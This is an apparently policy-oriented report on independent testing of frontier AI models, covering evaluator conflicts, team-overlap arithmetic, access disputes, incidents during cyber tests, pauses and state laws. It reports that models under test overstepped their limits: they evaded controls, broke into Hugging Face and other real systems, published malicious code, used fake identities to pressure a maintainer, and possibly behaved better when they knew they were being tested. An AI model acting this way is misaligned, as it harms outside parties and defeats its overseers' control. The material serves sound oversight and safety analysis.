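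The standard also bars the company under test from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI's assessor Goodfire, for example, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

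The Forum could close these gaps quickly by adding a few questions about past jobs, job offers and rival investors. Requiring disclosure would have few drawbacks, but banning everyone with a recent job at an AI company would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A middle course would be to let such people advise on the tests but leave the conclusions to colleagues without a conflict of interest.

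An evaluator's dependence on a company for access is harder to fix with a disclosure form, because the company still decides whether to invite the evaluator back. A guaranteed term would help, since an evaluator with two years of access could publish an unwelcome report in the third month and keep working. As the term ran out, though, the evaluator would again have a reason to be careful about publishing unwelcome findings.

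## Do several teams find more than one?

A tester's conflict of interest does less damage when a second team, with different ties, examines the same model. The second team may try things the first never thought of. But several small teams may each be weaker than one large one and all find the same easy flaws. A calculation with invented numbers shows when several small teams would do better than a single government hub.

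### One hub against three small teams

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and a hub finds each of them with a probability of 0.60. On average it finds 60. Three smaller teams each find a given flaw with a probability of 0.35, so each misses it with a probability of 0.65. If their methods are independent, one team's failure doesn't make the others any more likely to fail, and the chance that at least one team finds the flaw is:

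1 − 0.65^3 = 0.725

Together the small teams find about 73 flaws and beat the hub.

Real teams are rarely that independent. They hire from the same few companies, read the same research and often use the same software. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, adds that some third-party evaluators now develop their methods in tandem with the national institutes. If the three teams overlap so much that they count as only 1.5 independent teams, the result falls below the hub's:

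1 − 0.65^1.5 = 0.476

Access to classified information also gives the hub an advantage. Suppose a fifth of the flaws can be found only with classified information, which the hub has and the small teams lack. Even with independent methods, the teams then find only 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.58 of the total, slightly less than the hub. If the hub and the teams all test a model with 100 flaws, together they find about 71 of the 80 ordinary flaws, and the hub finds 12 of the 20 that require classified information, for a total of about 83.

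| Who tests the model | Flaws found, if none need secret knowledge | Flaws found, if 20 need it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub alone | 60 | 60 |
| Three independent teams | 73 | 58 |
| Three overlapping teams | 48 | 38 |
| Hub and three independent teams | 89 | 83 |
| Hub and three overlapping teams | 79 | 75 |

Adding the small teams to the hub helps in every case, even when they overlap heavily. The choice between the hub and the teams is much closer. If none of the flaws take secret knowledge to find, the small teams match the hub once their overlap is low enough that they count as about 2.1 independent teams. If the teams are fully independent, the hub does better than they do when more than about 17% of the flaws take secret knowledge to find.

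The calculation also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each small team has a 0.60 probability of finding each easy flaw and a 0.10 probability of finding each hard one. The average is still 0.35, but with no secret flaws the three teams together find about 60, the same as the hub. Even without copying one another, the teams tend to miss the same hard flaws.

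Severity matters too, because a team that finds 73 minor faults but misses a catastrophic one has done badly. The comparison is fair only if the three teams together cost about as much as the hub, and they may cost more if each builds its own tests.

### What outsiders have found

Outside teams find things that companies miss. Examples include the UK institute's discovery of more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and METR's work on Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July 2026 the institute found a different kind of problem in Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs.

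The institute listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". A count of findings can therefore exaggerate what a team has added, since many findings may come from the same few flaws.

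On the day the institute published, OpenAI disclosed that its contractor Irregular had seen similar behaviour in OpenAI's models. This second finding made the behaviour harder to dismiss as a quirk of one model or one test. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about cyber tests.

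Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of the institute's runs. At that rate, a team that ran the exercise three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The first team could therefore have found some of what a second team finds by running its own test more often. Other flaws appear only under particular conditions. The institute had given the model internet access, and a team working on a sealed network would not have seen the model contact a real person, however often it repeated the exercise.

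These cases don't show how often a second team adds something, because a team that finds nothing new has little to announce. Companies could measure this with a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30. The two teams have found 18 between them, so they have missed about 12.

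The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Two similar teams might both find the same 8 flaws instead of 4, which would put the estimated total at 15 and make the 14 flaws they had found look like almost all of them. Even so, a company could publish these counts without describing any flaws, and readers would learn much more from them than from a list of the firms it hired.

### When two teams disagree

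Two teams can test the same pair of models and find very different gaps between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of individual hacking skills. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws they scored 100% and 85%, and on avoiding detection 52% and 51%. The gap was much wider in the UK institute's Zero Energy range, where Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

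Both sets of results can be right. Sol already did so well on many of the short tasks that Astra had little room to do better. A long attack magnifies small differences because the model has to get through every stage. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete 20 steps in a row only 29% of the time.

Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's own experts saw it break into a browser with its official protections in place. When teams disagree about whether a model can do something dangerous, the success should usually count for more, because it proves that the ability exists, while a failure may mean only that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. This is a strong reason to have more than one team measure dangerous abilities, even if one is much better than the rest.

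Agreement between teams can also mislead. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both cited outside testing that was consistent with the company's own view of how much AI was speeding up its research. But when METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied on remote access to the model and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A second opinion based partly on the first team's information counts for less than an independent one. METR refers readers to its later assessment, which used far more internal information and corrected Anthropic's public description of the speed-up.

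Anthropic and the UK institute both examined Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions and found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. A third team could not settle this by repeating the exercise, since the models might recognise that version too. It would need a more realistic test or a way to look inside the model.

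### Comparable scores and varied tests

A hub can give every model the same task, tools and computing budget, so differences in scores probably reflect differences between the models. It can also follow progress over time. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023 with steadily harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones would mean little if different teams had tested the two groups in different ways.

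Companies can make their results somewhat comparable by running the same public benchmark. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. But then everyone depends on one set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 100%, so the benchmark can no longer show whether a later model is better. Astra did much worse on OpenAI's set of newer flaws and reached only 42.4% on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the Italian company's blog. A government that looked only at the ExploitBench score would learn little about how Astra handled new flaws.

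Shared tests also make teams less independent. Three teams that ran the same questions on the same version of a model would miss the same flaws. In the invented example, they would together find 35 flaws, the same as one team, instead of 73.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and to protect their criteria against gaming. They accept that a single audit may cover only some dangers, provided all the audits together cover every important one. Testers could apply the same principle by running a small common set of questions for comparison and spending most of their time on their own tests.

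### How government institutes share the work

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. Members also tested models in different languages.

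Dividing work by language is a good way to reduce overlap. A Kenyan team that questions a model in Swahili will probably find failures that a London team working in English would miss, even if the London team is much larger. The joint exercises also help institutes learn why their scores differ.

The network does not give its members access to unreleased models. Each institute still depends on the companies for that. The companies are mostly American, and few institutes can expect as much cooperation as Britain has had. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered to open the UK institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

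Smaller countries that borrow British testers would gain skills they could not easily afford. But if they do this instead of training their own testers, there would be fewer independent teams, and more countries would be affected whenever Britain loses access to a model.

### The dispute over British access

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department warned Britain, in effect, that it could lose access to American models, by telling Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two strongest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain sought an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic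 had offered it. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch", the German broadcaster DW reported. The restrictions were temporary, and in July the UK institute was testing Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency had just received the older Mythos 5, but not the new model. The UK institute could still use Fable 5.1,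 the public version, but that version's stronger safeguards would have hidden much of what the model could do.

The timing looked awkward because the institute had published its unflattering findings about Mythos 5 less than a month earlier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to those findings. Retaliation seems unlikely, because Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations would get Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic and the institute also published their reports on the July test together in October.

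A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and justified the request "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called news of the request the institute's second blow of the month.

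The American official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either American testers had finished with Astra first, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The reversal came on 11 October. The Telegraph reported that companies could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that Britain was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

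The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute waited longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph reported the change.

### What Britain has had since October

Both companies have let the institute test new models again. The institute had four days of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, including access to a version without cyber safeguards. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review shows that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the institute's testing. Anthropic published the card on the day it released the model, so the institute must have had access beforehand.

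That is good evidence that access has returned, but not that it is as good as before. The length of the institute's access to Mythos 5.2 is not public, and the institute has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Under the reported reversal, companies may share their models but don't have to, and the White House could make the same request again before the next release.

### Relying on another country's hub

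To examine an unreleased American model, British testers need permission from the company and, in practice, from the US government. The British government controls neither decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded that any national AI strategy that relies on the government's testing institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". That looks too pessimistic, since the testers regained access within weeks of his remark, but they had done nothing to lose it and could do little to restore it.

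Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Such a law in Britain could stop companies from selling untested models there, and it might have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse September's request. It would have been much less useful in June, when handing over a model to comply with it would have broken an American order.

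The United States also loses something when it shuts Britain out. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. In the invented example with secret flaws, losing the hub cuts the number of flaws found from 83 to 58 when three independent teams are also at work, and from 60 to none when the hub works alone, as it does for a country that relies on a single foreign hub.

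Open models are a partial fallback, because no government can easily stop a foreign institute from testing a model that anyone can download. But the best open models trail the closed ones, so a country that relied on them would learn about new hacking abilities months after the first companies and governments had those abilities.

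## Can the tests themselves do harm?

A red team has to let a model attack a computer network to find out how well it can do so. The team usually removes the model's safeguards first and relies on the test network having no connection to real ones. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies.

Cyber tests carry more of this risk than ordinary use does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs after its own incidents. A model that went outside a test's limits once in 10,000 runs would do so about 14 times in that many. The tests' lack of safeguards also adds to the risk. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to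 compromise infrastructure during one such test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

### Three sets of incidents

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, on test networks built by its contractor Irregular | The institute |
| Start of the harmful activity | 11 July, at Hugging Face | January, in the earliest of four incidents | 25 July |
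| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a search of old records | The institute's security team |
| When the tester found out | 19–20 July | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 28 July |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July for three, 9 September for the fourth | 4 August |

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests.

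### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant its test to have no direct internet access. The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software flaws with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had previously solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere and sharing what they found on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

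OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

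Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own tests. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part, it did not mention the earlier warnings. It described them in its full report five weeks later, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour.

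OpenAI concluded that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also isolated its test computers more strictly and paused some of its training.

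### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company had noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.

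In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. These break-ins might never have become known if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

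Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. By then it was at least six months old. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This revision is a good reason to treat any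 tester's first account of its own accident, even a prompt one, as provisional.

Anthropic paused third-party cyber tests of its unreleased models and began using software that blocks suspicious actions in real time. It acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to several precautions. They should keep the test off the internet by default and check that it is isolated before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the runs live.

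### The UK institute's open connection

In the British test, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have, including the chance to download tools. Seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges. In ten of those attempts, agents acted against real people or organisations.

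In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had accepted the risk of an open connection when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders, because that had not seemed necessary.

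The alert came from general network monitoring, since the institute had no system designed to watch this test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They reported the activity to GitHub, which hosted the software project, and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. Anthropic later did its own study of Mythos 5's behaviour, and the institute said it intended to bring in METR as well.

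AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

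### Did the kind of institution make a difference?

The institute stopped its test within an hour of an alarm, while OpenAI let a test continue after the alarm in June. The institute's alarm was clearer, though, because its staff quickly found malicious code on a public website, whereas OpenAI's responders saw unusual activity inside the company's own research systems. The institute had also chosen to leave its internet connection open, while OpenAI had tried to close its own.

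The published numbers cannot settle the question. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of the institute's 122 runs, or 8%, and in 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about 0.004%. The institute's rate was roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two rates are not comparable. The institute counted attempts at one hard challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have got online, and most of its tests were properly closed off. A tester that has disclosed no incidents may also have looked for them less thoroughly. If a classified test went wrong, the public might never hear about it.

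The design of the tests seems to have mattered more than who ran them. In all three sets of cases, models with reduced safeguards faced tasks that were very hard or impossible to complete as intended, and no live monitoring stopped them in time. Companies and governments can both make these mistakes.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the internet connection, and neither did so carefully enough. A government hub and a company could easily have the same misunderstanding. Whenever one organisation tests another's model, one of them needs clear responsibility for checking that the model is isolated from the internet before the test starts.

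Testers also can't count on better-behaved models to solve the problem. When Anthropic simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards, and recommends practising emergency shutdowns.

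### A few secure sites, or many?

The institute needed several teams, outside help and about two months to complete the first phase of its containment improvements, and a small contractor or non-profit might struggle to do the same. One solution would be to hold the most dangerous tests at a few secure sites, where testers from different organisations could bring their own tasks. Most biology and chemistry tests would not need to move, because the model in them can only answer questions and so cannot break into anything, although testers would still have to protect its answers.

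The institute's later Zero Energy test also had a set-up mistake, but containment limited the harm. The network had no internet connection, so the mistake made the results harder to interpret but didn't put outsiders at risk. The models performed well enough for the test to be informative, so testers can learn a great deal without an open connection.

Secure sites would do little about accidents inside the companies. OpenAI's agents were already misusing its systems in May, during training runs that no outside hub would have hosted.

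Bringing many companies' models together at one site also means that one leak could expose them all, and the site would probably attract more determined attackers. Suppose five companies each give a model with its safeguards off to four outside testers, and each of these 20 arrangements has a 5% chance of a leak each year. There would be one leak a year on average, but the chance of all five companies' models leaking in the same year would be only about 1 in 4,500. At a single site ten times as secure as each of these arrangements, the chance each year of a leak that could expose all five models would be 1 in 200.

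The harm from a leak depends on what the site holds. In Anthropic's recommended set-up, the model stays on the company's servers and the test environment connects to it remotely. A thief who stole the site's login details could use the model without its safeguards only until the company cut off access, whereas someone who stole the model's weights could keep using it indefinitely. A hub should therefore avoid storing weights when remote access is enough. It may have to store them for some classified tests, if the government cannot let its questions leave a secure network.

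Another danger is that agents on shared computers can help one another. In both the OpenAI and British incidents, agents that were supposed to be working separately left messages for one another and used each other's discoveries. A site that tested several companies' models at once would have to isolate them from each other as well as from the internet. Otherwise, if one model found a weakness, the others could use it too.

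A single site would also have no backup if it had to close. While the UK institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could still use Irregular's results on Astra. If every outside cyber test had depended on one site, a pause there would have forced the companies to delay their releases or go ahead without outside cyber tests.

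Two or three sites would avoid that problem and still be much easier to inspect than dozens of separate test networks. They could follow one public security standard, which would also make it harder for a company to refuse a tester access by citing vague security concerns. Each company could keep its weights on its own servers and give a site access to one model for the duration of the test.

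## Who can act on a serious finding?

A test that uncovers a dangerous ability does no good until someone fixes the model, restricts who can use it, or withholds it. Testers can rarely do any of this themselves, so they have to convince someone who may have a lot to lose from a delay.

### One finding, four routes

Suppose a tester discovers, a week before a launch, that a model will write working attack code for any customer who keeps asking.

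When a lab's own red team finds a serious problem, engineers can start fixing it the same day, but postponing the launch requires a decision by more senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders make that decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. The company also decides what the public learns, although California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers.

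A contractor reports the finding to its client. It can refuse to soften the report, but it cannot order the client to fix the problem, and its contract determines what it may publish. A non-profit is usually freer to speak. METR, for instance, publicly corrected Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but it could not make Anthropic change a model.

A government hub reports to the company and to its own ministers. When the UK institute found weaknesses in GPT-5, OpenAI fixed them before release. If a company refused to fix a weakness, the institute could not stop the launch. Ministers could put pressure on the company, warn the public or prepare defences. The hub could also publish the finding, which few contractors could do without permission. This threat is limited because a company embarrassed by a hub may not give it access to the next model.

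American officials have gone beyond persuasion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two strongest models, although that instruction did not come out of the voluntary testing scheme.

### How OpenAI stopped its own work

OpenAI chose on its own to halt parts of its work on safety grounds several times in 2026. In July, a model built for long tasks failed while staff were trying it out, in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again.

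The August pause was larger. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and adds that the company's own framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level. That decision slowed development and led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model 27 days later.

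On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and strengthened its systems' isolation.

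This was a much better response than in June, when on-call staff advised that a suspicious run need not stop. It was still slow by OpenAI's own 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, though the company may have put this alert in a lower class. OpenAI also kept launching products, releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days into the pause.

OpenAI has since described a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function, and output also stops if the control system fails. But a faster switch would have saved little time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do.

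### The new release reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop the training or cancel the release.

The review before internal deployment may matter most, because a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's source code and staff messages on Slack. OpenAI says it also uses third-party tests before publicly releasing its most capable models.

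OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the group settles disagreements about whether to do so. This gives employees a way to challenge managers who they think are hiding a problem, although the group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. The company calls that an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

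The pauses show that a company can act against its short-term interest. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. But OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and a rival that found the same problem would have been free to continue.

### The models that Washington reportedly rejected

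On 6 December 2026, VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the American scheme is much less voluntary than Executive Order 14409 makes it look.

The claim needs care because VandeHei cites no source for it, named or anonymous, and identifies no model, company or legal power. His words "rejected" and "pulled back" could describe very different uses of power. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, asked for a fix first or refused to let certain partners have the model. "Pulled back" suggests that somebody already had it, perhaps only a few customers.

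In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) relays a July CNBC story in which two unnamed people said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these early users themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary.

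Both descriptions could be accurate. A company may comply with a request it could legally refuse, because the government buys AI products and can restrict their sale abroad. Anthropic had particular reason to take such a request seriously, since President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop working with it.

Officials can press a company privately, which works quickly and avoids revealing which model is worth stealing. VandeHei calls the recent cooperation between government and companies "smart, proactive thinking". But the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they had quarrelled with its maker.

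### Why a clean audit may not mean a safe model

Laws can require outsiders to test a model, to audit the company, or both. A company can pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Suppose its framework promises only to ask the model a short set of biology questions before each release. An auditor can confirm that staff asked the questions, recorded the answers and got the right signatures, even though nobody has checked whether the model could help with a cyberattack. A company with a harmless model can also fail an audit because records are missing.

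Most companies promise so little in their written frameworks that an audit against those promises would often be easy to pass. Audits can still catch problems that model tests miss, such as an alarm that nobody answers.

### What the law requires

| Place | Main duties | Outside testing or audit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models | Outside evaluators for companies that sign the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
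| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Not compulsory |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Left almost entirely to the developer |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and risk summaries | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

The European Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code sets out when a developer needs independent assessments. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees that qualified outsiders, as well as its own staff, will evaluate a model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.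 It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, but both could come to cover many cases. The company makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar. The second exception will apply more often if skilled testers stay scarce, so a rule meant to create demand for evaluators may have the least effect where they are hardest to find. The AI Act has more force than the Code. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses.

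California relies on disclosure. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. This approach suits a fast-changing field and should give lawmakers better information for the next law, but it does not require outside testing before a model is released.

New York's similar law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the state should require independent assessment.

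Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to be audited every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law regulates the auditors' access and the publication of results. The group, which campaigns for such laws, describes the auditors' job as verifying safety protocols and legal compliance, which is valuable but different from red teaming each new model.

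Other states are taking steps to regulate AI audits. California will require auditors to join a state registry before selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### The Massachusetts provision

Massachusetts could become the first American state to require outside testing of the models themselves. Its Senate passed a provision, Section 164, that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Developers would hire evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

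The provision is part of an economic development bill. The House passed its version by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July 2026, without any rules on frontier AI. The Senate added them on 24 July, and three negotiators from each chamber have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. The bill will fail unless both chambers pass the same text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

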